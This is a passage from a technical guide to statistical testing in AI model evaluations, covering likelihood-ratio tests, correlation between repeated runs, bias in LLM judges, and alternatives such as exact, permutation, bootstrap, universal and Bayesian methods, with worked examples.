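For every n, this is exactly the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, although the hypothesis restricts only one parameter. The 3.84 threshold therefore has a size of 14.7%, as it did for exponential times with an unknown minimum. In *On the Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio* (1956), Hogg proved that for certain distributions of this kind, the likelihood-ratio statistic always has twice the degrees of freedom that Wilks' theorem gives.

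The same doubling affects a comparison of two models' maximums. If A's best score in 20 runs is 0.62 and B's is 0.55, T is 4.79. The p-value is 0.091 with two degrees of freedom, but an evaluator who assumed one would report 0.029.

This case is idealised, because real scores rarely stay equally common right up to a sharp limit. If their density near the limit falls to zero faster than in proportion to the distance from it, the Fisher information is finite and the usual theory can apply again.

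### Counting runs as if they were tasks

A much more common error is to treat repeated runs as independent items. Suppose a model attempts each of 20 tasks ten times. It passes 9 runs on each of 12 tasks and 1 run on each of the other 8, for 116 passes in 200 runs. If an evaluator tests these as 200 independent trials against a success rate of 50%, T is 5.14 and the p-value is 0.023.

But the second run of a task mostly repeats what the first one showed. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how strongly: it is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. With R runs per task, the variance of the overall pass rate is larger than the binomial formula implies by a factor of

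1 + (R − 1)ρ

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the 200 runs carry as much information about tasks in general as 36 runs on 36 different tasks. T is also 5.5 times too large on average, and the nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 40% of the time. Here are the sizes for other designs when the number of tasks is large:

| Runs per task | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
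|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 26% | 33% |
| 10 | 31% | 40% | 48% |
| 50 | 62% | 70% | 75% |

More runs make the error worse, because the evaluator claims more independent evidence while the number of tasks stays the same.

Correlations this high are normal. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median correlation was 0.744, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. With intervals that allowed for this correlation, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

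Agents are less consistent, but their repeated runs on the same question are still correlated enough to matter. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps. Yet one of the formulas they recommend treats all runs as independent. GPT-4o attempted the 26 hardest questions 64 times each and succeeded in 6.6% of runs. For these results, that formula gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Allowing for the correlation of 0.30 raises it to about 2.7 points.

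### The general result for a wrong likelihood

John Kent worked out in 1982 what happens when a wrong likelihood breaks the match between the curvature and the variance of the slope. In large samples, T behaves like

λ₁Z₁² + λ₂Z₂² + … + λ_kZ_k²

where k is the number of restrictions and the Z's are independent standard normal variables. The weights λ compare the true variance of the estimates with the variance that the likelihood implies. If the likelihood is correct, every weight is 1 and the sum is an ordinary chi-square variable.

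With one restriction, T is a chi-square variable multiplied by a single number, which is 5.5 for ten runs and a correlation of 0.5. *Likelihood confidence intervals for misspecified Cox models* (2025) derives the same pattern for a standard model of survival times and estimates the multiplier from the data. The error grows with more restrictions. If three models each attempt their own 20 tasks under the same conditions, both weights are 5.5, and a test of equal success rates with the usual cut-off of 5.99 rejects 58% of the time when the rates are equal. If some models are more consistent than others, the weights differ, and dividing T by a single number does not correct it.

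A weighted sum can also appear when an analyst estimates one quantity separately, such as a grader's error rate, and then treats it as known. *On the asymptotic behaviour of the pseudolikelihood ratio test statistic* (Chen and Liang, 2010) studies such plug-in tests, including cases where a parameter is on its boundary.

### Three corrections for repeated runs

The simplest correction is to average the runs on each task and analyse the averages. In the example, this leaves twelve values of 0.9 and eight of 0.1. A t test of whether their mean is 0.5 gives a p-value of 0.38 instead of 0.023. If two models attempt the same tasks, the value for each task is the difference between their averages. This method makes no assumption about how runs on a task are related, but the t test needs enough tasks for the mean of these values to be roughly normal.

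A second option keeps the binomial likelihood and rescales it. Chandler and Bate (2007), in *Inference for clustered data using the independence loglikelihood*, estimate the weights from the variation between clusters, which here are tasks. For a single success rate, if x is the number of passes on a task and p̂ is the overall pass rate, the estimated weight is

λ = (sum over tasks of (x − Rp̂)²)/(total runs × p̂(1 − p̂))

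The weight is 6.3 in the example, so the corrected T is 5.14/6.3 = 0.82, with a p-value of 0.37. *Introducing chandwich* (Northrop and Chandler, 2023) describes software for this method and applies it to tumour counts in 71 groups of rats. The adjustment raised the standard error of the tumour rate from 0.0086 to 0.0131, which implies a weight of about 2.3.

Robust scaling needs many tasks because the weight is an estimate. Even if the task averages are normally distributed, comparing the corrected T with 3.84 gives a false positive rate of about 7% with 20 tasks and 15% with five. The t test accounts for the uncertainty in the weight, so it is better for small evaluations.

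The third correction puts the differences between tasks into the likelihood as random effects, as Kuhn and Couch did. It can handle unequal numbers of runs and other predictors, but testing a variance component raises the boundary problems already described. A random effect for task difficulty alone assumes that A's advantage over B is the same on every task. Suppose that both models attempt the same 20 tasks ten times each, and that the variance of this advantage across tasks is a fifth of the variance between runs. For normally distributed scores, ignoring this variation in the advantage nearly doubles T and gives a size of about 16%. Adding a second random effect for the advantage removes this error if there are enough tasks to estimate its variance.

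None of these methods provides information about tasks that the evaluator did not run. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14% compared with one run per problem. Two or three runs are enough to estimate the correlation, and they recommend spending the rest of the budget on new problems. More runs are worthwhile when new tasks are expensive. With the variances they measured, the most precise design for a given budget has about 0.53√c runs per task, where c is the cost of a new task divided by the cost of a run. That is 5 runs if a task costs 88 times as much as a run, and 17 if 1,000 times as much.

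### When the claim is only about these tasks

The corrections above assume that the evaluator wants to generalise to similar tasks. If the claim is only about accuracy on the tasks in the set, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, differences in difficulty between the tasks do not add sampling error. The only uncertainty then comes from the runs, and if the runs on each task are independent of one another, the evaluator does not need to correct for within-task correlation.

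Pooling all runs into one binomial count is then too cautious. In the example, the model passes 90% of runs on some tasks and 10% on others, so its results on any one task vary less than they would if it had a 58% chance on every task. A standard error based on the variation within tasks gives a p-value of about 0.0003 against an average rate of 50% on these 20 tasks. The 116 passes are therefore strong evidence about this set but almost none about tasks in general (p = 0.38). The pooled p-value of 0.023 is too large for the first claim and too small for the second. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern, with pooled intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

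A single task, such as the Zero Energy cyber range, can support only the narrower claim, and a binomial analysis of independent runs is enough for that.

### Automated graders

Correcting T for its variance does not help if the scores are biased towards one model. Evaluators increasingly use a language model as a judge because human grading is slow and expensive. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* lists some known biases, including a tendency to give higher grades to models from the judge's own family, to longer answers and to particular styles.

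Suppose models A and B both truly succeed in 20% of runs. The judge passes every success, but also wrongly passes 2% of A's failures and 10% of B's, perhaps because B writes longer answers. The judge's pass rates are then 21.6% for A and 28% for B. With 100 independent runs per model, a nominal 5% test finds a significant difference about 18% of the time. With 500 runs per model, it does so about 65% of the time. Yet the judge agrees with the truth on 95% of runs, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.86, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect".

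In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated many such biases. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, and returned to the nominal rate only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail scores, higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. High agreement can increase false positives because a consistent judge adds little random noise, which makes a small bias easier to detect. The test then correctly finds that the judge scored the models differently, even though the models themselves do not differ.

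Arawjo also gives an example with real data. Six AI judges graded 860 essays on four topics, and their average scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human ratings of a random subset. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the scores of trained human raters, who had graded all the essays, did not (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly been too generous on one topic.

The remedy Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human grades to correct a large set of automated ones. For an average score, it works as follows:

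1. The judge grades every run.
2. Humans grade a random subset from each model.
3. The evaluator averages the human grade minus the judge's grade over that subset.
4. The evaluator adds this average to the judge's overall mean, and includes the uncertainty of both in the standard error.

In the example, the expected corrections are −1.6 points for A and −8 points for B, which bring both models back to 20%. With 500 runs and 30 human grades per model, the basic version estimates the difference between the models with a standard error of about 6 points. The standard error is about 10 points with the human grades alone and a misleading 2.7 points with the judge's scores alone. On Arawjo's essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays for human grading, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

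The evaluator must choose the items that humans grade at random, and cannot also use them to improve the judge's instructions. In a paired comparison, humans must grade both models on the same items. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human grades per model. The judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its grades and the human ones is 0.4 or more, which makes the human sample about 1.5 times as informative. Below 0.2, the human grades alone do about as well.

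Another approach estimates the judge's bias within the regression. *Skewed Score* (2025) includes one coefficient for the difference between human and automated graders and another for the difference between two models. The first coefficient captures bias that is the same for every model, which does not create false differences between them. Bias that varies between models can, and estimating it requires an interaction term. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) tested for such interactions in ratings of simulated counselling sessions. For all five outcomes, the gap between human experts and automated evaluators depended on which AI counsellor they were rating.

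Small human-graded subsets also bring back the problem of zero counts. In the example, the judge errs on only 1.6% of A's runs, so a sample of 30 human-graded runs would contain no judge errors 62% of the time. The correction for A and its apparent uncertainty would then both be zero, as if the judge were perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items for each model, one that the judge scores too high and one that it scores too low, each by the smallest possible amount, and disclosing them in the results.

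## Alternatives to the chi-square reference distribution

An evaluator who cannot trust the 3.84 cut-off can choose from several general alternatives. Some adjust T so that the chi-square distribution fits it better. Others find the distribution of T by simulation or by shuffling the data, and one uses a different likelihood ratio whose error rate has a simple upper limit. These methods address different failures of Wilks' conditions, and their power differs widely.

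### The Bartlett correction

If Wilks' theorem holds, the average of T under the null hypothesis equals its degrees of freedom. In small samples the average is usually somewhat higher. M. S. Bartlett proposed a correction in 1937:

1. Find the average of T under the null hypothesis at the actual sample size, from a formula or by simulation.
2. Divide that average by the degrees of freedom to get a correction factor.
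3. Divide T by the factor and compare the result with the usual cut-off.

For continuous data in regular models, correcting the average of T corrects nearly its whole distribution, so the error in the false-rejection rate shrinks like 1/n² instead of 1/n. With ten normally distributed scores and an unknown variance, the average of T is 1.17, and dividing T by this average lowers the size of the nominal 5% test from 7.0% to 5.0%. The test loses only the power it had gained by rejecting too often. The correction addresses only small sample size, so it does not help with boundaries, unidentified parameters or a wrong likelihood.

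This correction also does little for sparse counts, because rescaling T leaves the steps in its distribution as large as before. In the test of a 50% success rate with ten runs, the average of T is 1.06, so the correction lowers T for 8 passes from 3.85 to 3.63. That is just below the cut-off, so the size drops from 10.9% to 2.1%.

When successes are very rare, the standard formula can even correct in the wrong direction. For two models with n runs each and a shared success rate p, it gives a factor of

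1 + (1/(p(1 − p)) − 1)/(4n)

With 20 runs per model and a rate of 1%, the factor is 2.25. The true average of T is 0.47, because most datasets contain no successes and T is then zero. The formula therefore makes the test stricter when it already almost never rejects. More refined statistics exist, but Algeri and colleagues note that they are often hard to implement and that simulation is usually more practical.

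### Firth's penalty for infinite estimates

In 1993, David Firth proposed penalising the log-likelihood by adding half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information. In logistic regression, the information shrinks to zero as a success rate approaches 0 or 1, so the penalty pulls estimates away from those limits and keeps the log-odds finite.

For a single success rate, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to the data. If B succeeds in all three of its runs and A fails all three, the estimated rates become 87.5% and 12.5%. To test whether the rates differ, the evaluator maximises the penalised log-likelihood with and without the restriction that they are equal, then doubles the difference between the two maxima, as for the ordinary T. The result here is 5.06, compared with 8.32 without the penalty.

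The chi-square p-value for a statistic of 5.06 is 0.024, while Fisher's test gives 0.10 for the same data, so a finite estimate does not guarantee an accurate p-value. But with 20 runs per model and a shared success rate of 10%, the penalised test has a size of 3.9%, compared with 8.5% for the ordinary test. The penalised test loses some power because the penalty also shrinks real differences.

### The parametric bootstrap

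A parametric bootstrap replaces the chi-square distribution with a simulated one:

1. Fit the null hypothesis to the data, including any nuisance parameters.
2. Simulate a new dataset of the same size and structure from the fitted model.
3. Compute T for the simulated dataset, fitting both hypotheses again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed T, counting the observed value as one of them.

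The simulated data have the same steps, boundaries and searches as the real data, so the method can correct several failures at once. It usually loses little power, but it assumes that the likelihood is correct and that the fitted nuisance parameters are close enough to the truth. With 1,000 simulations, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so borderline results need more simulations.

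Donald Andrews showed in 2000 that the bootstrap can be inconsistent when a parameter is on its boundary, which means that its error does not vanish as the sample grows. His example is a normal mean that cannot be negative and whose true value is zero. The estimate is zero half the time. If the sample mean is one standard error above zero, however, the bootstrap simulates from that positive value, and only 16% of the simulated estimates are zero. More data shrink the standard error, but the sample mean is still just as likely to be one standard error above zero.

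This does not rule out a simulated test of whether a capability is absent, because the null hypothesis sets that capability to zero in the simulation. The problem arises when a nuisance parameter is on its boundary. Algeri and colleagues give the same warning and point to other estimators that avoid the problem, such as ones that set small estimates to zero.

The bootstrap's error can be modest. Suppose an evaluator tests for one skill while allowing for a second, the two skill estimates have a correlation of 0.5, and neither skill exists. The correct large-sample cut-off is 3.32. Half the time, noise makes the second skill appear to exist, and the bootstrap then gives a cut-off between 2.71 and 3.32. Even so, the test's size cannot exceed 5.8%.

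### Permutation tests

A permutation test shuffles the observed data and needs no likelihood. For separate runs, the evaluator randomly reassigns the results to the two models, keeping the number of runs for each. For shared items, the evaluator randomly chooses whether to swap the two models' scores on each item. The p-value is the share of arrangements in which the chosen statistic, such as T or the difference in means, is at least as large as in the real data.

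A permutation test corrects the problems caused by small samples and badly chosen score distributions. It requires the models to be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which is a stronger condition than equal averages. If model A always scores 0.5 and model B scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, their means are equal, but swapping their labels changes the distribution of the data. The test also cannot compare one model against a fixed threshold, because there is no second model to swap labels with.

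In a permutation test comparing two models, repeated runs of a task must stay together when the evaluator shuffles the scores. Five shared tasks allow only 32 ways to swap the two models' scores, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, however many times each model attempts each task. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six tasks.

For pass/fail data, the permutation test of T is Fisher's exact test when the runs are separate and the exact version of McNemar's test when the items are shared, so it loses as much power as those tests do.

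### Universal inference

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, proposed a test that needs no reference distribution:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate the parameters of the full model.
3. Compute the likelihood of the second part at that estimate.
4. Divide it by the highest likelihood that the null hypothesis can give the second part.
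5. Reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if this ratio is above 20.

The proof that the size is at most 5% is short. Suppose the null hypothesis is true. The highest null likelihood is at least as large as the likelihood at the true parameter value, so the ratio is at most

(likelihood of the second part at the estimate)/(likelihood of the second part at the truth)

The estimate depends only on the first part, so it is fixed while the second part varies. The ratio's average is the sum, over every possible second part, of the ratio times the true probability of that part. The true probability cancels the denominator, which leaves the sum of the probabilities that the estimated model gives to those datasets. That sum is at most 1, so the average is too. The ratio is never negative, so if it exceeded 20 more than 5% of the time, those occasions alone would bring its average above 1. It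 therefore exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time.

The argument uses no Taylor expansion or normal approximation, so it works at any sample size, even when parameters lie on a boundary or are unidentified. But it needs a correct likelihood, as *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) emphasises, so treating ten runs of a task as ten independent tasks would invalidate this test too.

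Because the split is random, two evaluators can get different answers from the same data. *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (2024), a review of methods for particle physics, describes the usual solution, averaging the ratio over many splits. The average still has an expected value of at most 1, so the cut-off of 20 remains valid. Averaging also prevents some failures of a single split. For scores spread evenly up to an unknown maximum, Wasserman and colleagues found that a single split gives an infinitely wide interval half the time, because the part used for the estimate does not contain the highest score.

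Universal inference also works for random effects, where the chi-square approximation can fail. *Universal inference for variance components* replaces the likelihood of the second part of the data with its likelihood given the first, because runs of the same task are related. Its intervals for one variance component are valid even when others are near zero. The paper also uses a more powerful version that multiplies the cut-off of 20 by a random number between 0 and 1. This keeps the size at or below 5%, but some results then depend on chance, as in the randomised version of Fisher's test.

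The main drawback is lower power. In *Gaussian universal likelihood ratio testing*, Dunn, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) studied normal data with known variance, for which the ordinary test is exact. The best universal version averaged over many splits of the data. By their large-sample formula, using it to test one mean amounts to raising the cut-off for T from 3.84 to 11.5. This reduces the false-positive rate to about 0.07%, but an effect that the ordinary test detects 80% of the time is detected only 28% of the time. Matching the ordinary test's precision would take about three times as much data, or about 1.5 times as much when there are many parameters.

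Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio*, looked for the data split that loses the least power, and proposed proportions that depend on the dimension of the hypothesis. An evaluator who tries several proportions has to average the resulting likelihood ratios or choose one proportion beforehand, because picking the largest likelihood ratio breaks the test's guaranteed limit on false positives.

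Universal inference is most useful for problems without another valid test, such as testing whether graded scores come from one group or two. Wasserman and colleagues simulated 200 observations from one normal group or from an equal mixture of two, testing at the 10% level. The universal test almost never gave a false alarm and had reasonable power once each group's mean was more than one standard deviation from the midpoint between them. A parametric bootstrap had more power and kept its false alarm rate below 10% in the simulation, but nobody has proved that this holds in general.

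### The cost of each method in one small comparison

The table applies these methods to the earlier result in which A fails all 20 runs and B succeeds in 3 of 20. The last two columns show how many successes B would need for significance at the 5% level, and how often B would reach that number if its true success rate were 20%. The universal test averages over all splits that put half of each model's runs in each part.

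| Method | p-value for 0 against 3 | Successes B needs | Power at a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T with the chi-square distribution | 0.036 | 3 | 79% |
| T with the Bartlett correction | 0.052 | 4 | 59% |
| Parametric bootstrap | 0.080 | 4 | 59% |
| Firth's penalty | 0.096 | 4 | 59% |
| Permutation test (here, Fisher's test) | 0.23 | 5 | 37% |
| Universal inference | 0.59 | 9 | 1% |

The first row's extra power is an artifact of the test's inflated size, which can reach 8.5%. Universal inference (last row) is a poor choice for comparing two success rates because exact tests are available and have far more power.

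### Simulations of small AI evaluations

Two simulation studies compare methods on data that resemble AI evaluations. Both examine confidence intervals and standard tests rather than T, so their results help an evaluator choose a replacement but do not measure the error of the 3.84 cut-off.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often various intervals contained the true rate. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem had the 92.5% coverage mentioned earlier. Intervals from resampling the items also had poor coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage at every size.

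For two models on separate questions, Bayesian intervals again did well, and intervals based on Fisher's test were too wide. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage.

This design favours the Bayesian methods, because the true rates came from the uniform distribution those methods used as their prior. An exact Bayesian 95% interval contains the true rate 95% of the time when averaged over its own prior, but its coverage at a particular rate can be much worse. For example, if a model's true success rate is 0.05% and it attempts 30 items, the recommended Bayesian interval never contains that rate, because even with no successes it starts at 0.08%. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of true rates, and found that Bayesian coverage was generally at least as good as that of intervals based on the central limit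 theorem.

Arawjo avoided the problem by fixing the true success rates at values from 2% to 98%, and also drew small samples from real benchmark results. With 15 to 100 items, the Wilson interval again did well, averaging 95.3% coverage. Ordinary bootstrap intervals averaged 82.5% coverage, and in the worst case contained the true rate only 17% of the time. This bootstrap resamples the observed items, unlike the parametric bootstrap of T. If a model fails every item, every resample contains only failures, so the interval contains only zero.

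Arawjo also compared tests for two models on the same pass/fail items. These are the results for simulated data with 20 to 100 items and a nominal level of 5%:

| Test | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate in any scenario | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar, exact | 1.0% | 5.3% | 28% |
| McNemar, mid-p | 1.9% | 7.7% | 33% |
| Permutation | 1.0% | 5.3% | 28% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 2.9% | 11.0% | 37% |
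| Studentised bootstrap | 6.2% | 19.0% | 37% |
| Bayesian | 4.2% | 19.3% | 37% |

The exact and permutation rows agree because they are the same test. Each scenario had only 300 simulated datasets, so a test with a true false-positive rate of 5% could easily reach 7.7% in one scenario by chance. The rates near 19% are too high to be due to chance. Arawjo recommends the mid-p test, as Fagerland and colleagues did. For graded scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the models' scores by size. Its average false-positive rate was 4.8% for continuous scores and 4.1% for five-point ratings.

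Arawjo's evalstats software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude the 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy range. Exact binomial calculations can still be used for those runs.

### The disagreement about paired data

The two studies disagree about how to compute intervals for the difference between two models tested on the same items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the correlation between the two models' results. In their simulations, its intervals had much better coverage in small samples than those based on the central limit theorem or the bootstrap.

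Arawjo tested it against a stronger alternative, the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one item to each kind of discordant result before applying the usual formula for a difference. If A alone passes 4 of 30 items and B alone passes none, the adjusted shares are 5/32 and 1/32. The 95% interval for A's advantage runs from −1.9 to 26.9 percentage points, which includes zero, although T for the same data is 5.55.

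In Arawjo's simulated data, the Bonett–Price interval had average coverage of 97.9% and minimum coverage of 91.7%, compared with 97.4% and 89.0% for the Bayesian interval. With 300 datasets per scenario, chance could explain the difference between the minimums. The Bayesian interval detected real differences slightly more often, 24% of the time compared with 20% for Bonett–Price.

Bonett–Price is simpler than the Bayesian method, and the case for it is stronger on larger sets. Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, probably because it draws candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. As data accumulate, fewer draws fit well enough to get much weight. A better sampling method could fix this, so it is not an argument against Bayesian analysis in general.

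### Hierarchical Bayesian models and their priors

HiBayES, the AISI framework, builds a Bayesian model of the whole evaluation. The evaluator gives each AI model, domain and subdomain its own parameter and assumes that related parameters come from a common distribution. The result is a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible different parameter values are given the data.

Because of the common distribution, the estimate for a task with little data also draws on results from the other tasks. If a model passes 1 of 2 runs on one task and about 80% of its runs on similar tasks, the estimate for the first task moves from 50% towards 80%. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Luettgau and colleagues argue that it keeps estimates stable in small evaluations and makes them less likely to exaggerate differences.

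The Bayesian approach avoids several of Wilks' conditions because it does not compare T with a reference distribution. A prior for a variance spreads probability over positive values, so the estimate need not be zero, and a suitable prior keeps the estimated log-odds finite when a model always succeeds. The likelihood still has to be right, and a Bayesian interval does not by itself limit the false alarm rate. Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the framework with real benchmark results, for which the true success rates are unknown, so those examples cannot show how often its intervals miss the true values.

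They also propose concluding that two AI models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky with little data. If A passes 100 of 200 runs and B passes 1 of 2, a uniform prior gives 95% intervals of about 43% to 57% for A and 9% to 91% for B. By that rule the models are equivalent, although B's true rate could easily be 20%. It is safer to test whether the interval for the difference in pass rates lies within a margin that the evaluator chose in advance.

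The usual objection to Bayesian methods is that the prior is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that readers can criticize an explicit prior, whereas the assumptions of other methods can be hidden. They add that a uniform prior is also an assumption, often an unreasonable one, because evaluators usually know something about a task's difficulty. They recommend using mildly informative priors and simulating data from them to check that they make sense. Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors so that the results depend mainly on the benchmark. Arawjo mostly uses frequentist methods, partly because many users find it hard to choose priors.

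The choice of prior matters most when a model has never succeeded. In the HiBayES examples, the prior for average log-odds is a standard normal distribution, which puts the success rate between 12% and 88% with 95% probability. That is a mild assumption for an ordinary benchmark, but it gives a rate below 1% a probability of only about two in a million. If an evaluator uses this prior for a single model that has failed all 50 of its runs, the estimated chance of success on the next run is 5.8%, compared with 1.9% under the uniform prior and 1.0% under the Jeffreys prior. After 10 successes in 50 runs, all three priors give estimates between 21% and 23%.

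An evaluator who has seen no successes should therefore report results under several priors, including one that allows for very low rates. The exact upper limit on the success rate, 5.8% for 50 failures, requires no prior and is a useful comparison. The estimate above is also 5.8%, but it is an average, so the match is a coincidence.

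## Which conditions to check first

Each alternative to the chi-square distribution corrects only some failures, so an evaluator has to find out which ones are present. It makes sense to start with the failures that adding test items would not fix, because the remedies for small samples assume that the other conditions hold. Algeri and colleagues provide a table matching remedies to conditions, in which only nonparametric methods require none of the five.

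This order can also save money, since an evaluator who counts successes first might buy a hundred more tasks for a test that would be wrong even with a million. Finishing the list is still useful after finding a problem, because several conditions can fail together, as they do in the search for a hidden skill.

### Two models and 24 tasks

Suppose two models each attempt the same 24 tasks once. The older model passes none and the newer one passes four. The grader wrongly passes 2% of failed runs, so the floor rate is 2%. The evaluator wants to test two null hypotheses. The first is that the newer model lacks the capability and passes only through grader error. The second is that the two models have the same success rate.

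**Is the null hypothesis on a boundary?** The capability test's null hypothesis is on a boundary, because real ability cannot be negative. T is 10.48, and Chernoff's mixture gives a p-value of 0.0006, half the p-value from the ordinary chi-square distribution. The null hypothesis for the comparison between the models is not on a boundary, since the newer model could be better or worse. This is true even though the older model scored zero, because the grader's errors make its true pass rate at least 2%, so a larger sample would move the estimate away from zero.

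**Does any parameter lose its meaning?** The evaluator can set the tested parameter to its null value and see whether another parameter drops out of the formula. None does here. One would if the evaluator noticed that the four solved tasks were all short and then tested for a drop in success at some unknown task length, because setting the drop to zero removes that length from the formula.

**Does every new task add a parameter?** It does in a logistic regression with a separate difficulty parameter for each task, so more tasks would not make that regression's chi-square p-value more accurate. Here the regression would give a T of 11.09 and a p-value of 0.0009. The comparison actually depends only on the four discordant tasks, all of which favour the newer model. Its T is half as large, at 5.55, with a chi-square p-value of 0.019 that would become more accurate with more tasks.

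**What are the independent units, and does the likelihood suit the scores?** Each pass/fail score must follow a Bernoulli distribution, but the 24 tasks may not be 24 independent units. If they are six exploits with four variants each, and all four successes are variants of the same exploit, then the models differ on only one independent group and the exact p-value is 1.

Grader errors could also undermine the capability finding. If the grader wrongly passes 2% of runs and its errors are independent, the chance of four or more false passes in 24 runs is 0.12%. If instead one misleading output can fool the grader on all four variants of an exploit, and this happens to 2% of exploits, the chance of four or more false passes across the six exploits is 11%. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government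 AI institutes, recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. With only four successes, the evaluator should also read all four transcripts.

The floor rate needs its own check, because four successes in 24 are significant at the 5% level only if the floor rate is at most 5.9%. If the 2% figure came from one false pass in 50 failed runs, the true rate could be as high as 9.1% (one-sided 95% limit), which is too high to support the finding. Four false passes in 200 failed runs would also give 2%, but the upper limit would be about 4.5%, which is below the 5.9% threshold.

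Both tests have far too little data for the chi-square approximation. The floor rate implies about half an expected success in 24 runs, and the comparison has only four discordant tasks. For the capability test, the binomial distribution gives p = 0.0012, which is twice the mixture's value but leads to the same conclusion. For the comparison, the exact p-value is 0.125 and the mid-p value is 0.0625, so the chi-square p-value of 0.019 is too small.

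*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports a similar reversal in real data. The study compared AI judges with human listeners on audio clips containing deliberate flaws, making 48 comparisons of at most eight clips each. Approximate intervals that ignored the pairing flagged seven differences, but only two were significant in an exact McNemar test. The paper treats the other five as underpowered rather than disproved, which seems right, since in three of them every discordant clip favoured the same judge. A 5–0 split is significant by the mid-p test but not by the exact one. The two differences that were significant in the exact test were both 8–0 splits (p = 0.008), and neither would pass a Bonferroni correction for 48 comparisons.

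A common rule is to choose the test by the number of discordant items. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), for example, uses the exact McNemar test below 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected version at 25 or more. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both versions at any sample size. The mid-p test works both below and above the threshold, so an evaluator who uses it doesn't need the rule.

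### The checks in one table

"Too small" in the third column means the chi-square p-value overstates the evidence and causes false alarms. "Too large" means the test misses real effects.

| Condition | Quick check | Usual error in the p-value | Do more items help? | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis on a boundary | Is the tested value the lowest or highest allowed? | Too large | No | Chi-square mixture, or an exact test if successes are few |
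| Parameter without meaning | Does another parameter drop out under the null hypothesis? | Too small | No | Crossing method, or simulation that repeats the whole search |
| Parameters that grow with the items | Does each new task add one? | Too small | No, but more runs per task can | McNemar mid-p test or conditional logistic regression |
| Dependent results | Could one cause explain several results? | Too small for claims about new tasks | Not if the analysis still counts the wrong units | One average per task or group of tasks |
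| Unsuitable score distribution | Are there many exact zeros or ones, or an unknown limit? | Either | Usually not | Permutation test |
| Too little information | How many successes, failures or discordant items does the null hypothesis predict? | Either | Yes, if their outcomes are uncertain | Exact or mid-p test |

Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a plausible p-value doesn't show that the conditions hold.

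### Simulating the size of the test

The last check measures how often the planned test gives a false alarm:

1. Write down a model of the whole evaluation in which the null hypothesis is true, including repeated runs, groups of related tasks and grader errors.
2. List the nuisance parameters and choose a range of plausible values for each, from earlier evaluations if possible.
3. At each combination of values, simulate 10,000 evaluations of the planned size.
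4. Analyse every simulated dataset exactly as the real one, including any search for the best fit.
5. Record how often the test rejects. With 10,000 simulations, a rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.
6. Take the highest rate as the size. If it is too high, raise the cut-off until the highest rate is at most 5%, or choose another test.

If the plausible range comes from the same data as the test, it might miss the true value. To guarantee a limit on the false positive rate, the evaluator can use a 99.9% confidence interval as the range and add 0.001 to the resulting p-value.

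For pass/fail data, a computer can often avoid simulation error by listing every possible result and adding up the probabilities, as Fagerland and colleagues did.

In the 24-task comparison, the nuisance parameter is the share of discordant tasks. The data put it between about 5% and 37%. Adding up the probabilities for several values in that range gives these sizes for nominal 5% tests:

| Tasks under the null hypothesis | T above 3.84 | T above 4.5 | Mid-p | Exact |
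|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% discordant | 2.5% | 0.3% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 10% discordant | 7.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 20% discordant | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 30% discordant | 8.0% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 9 tasks that each model solves half the time, 15 that neither can solve | 10.2% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

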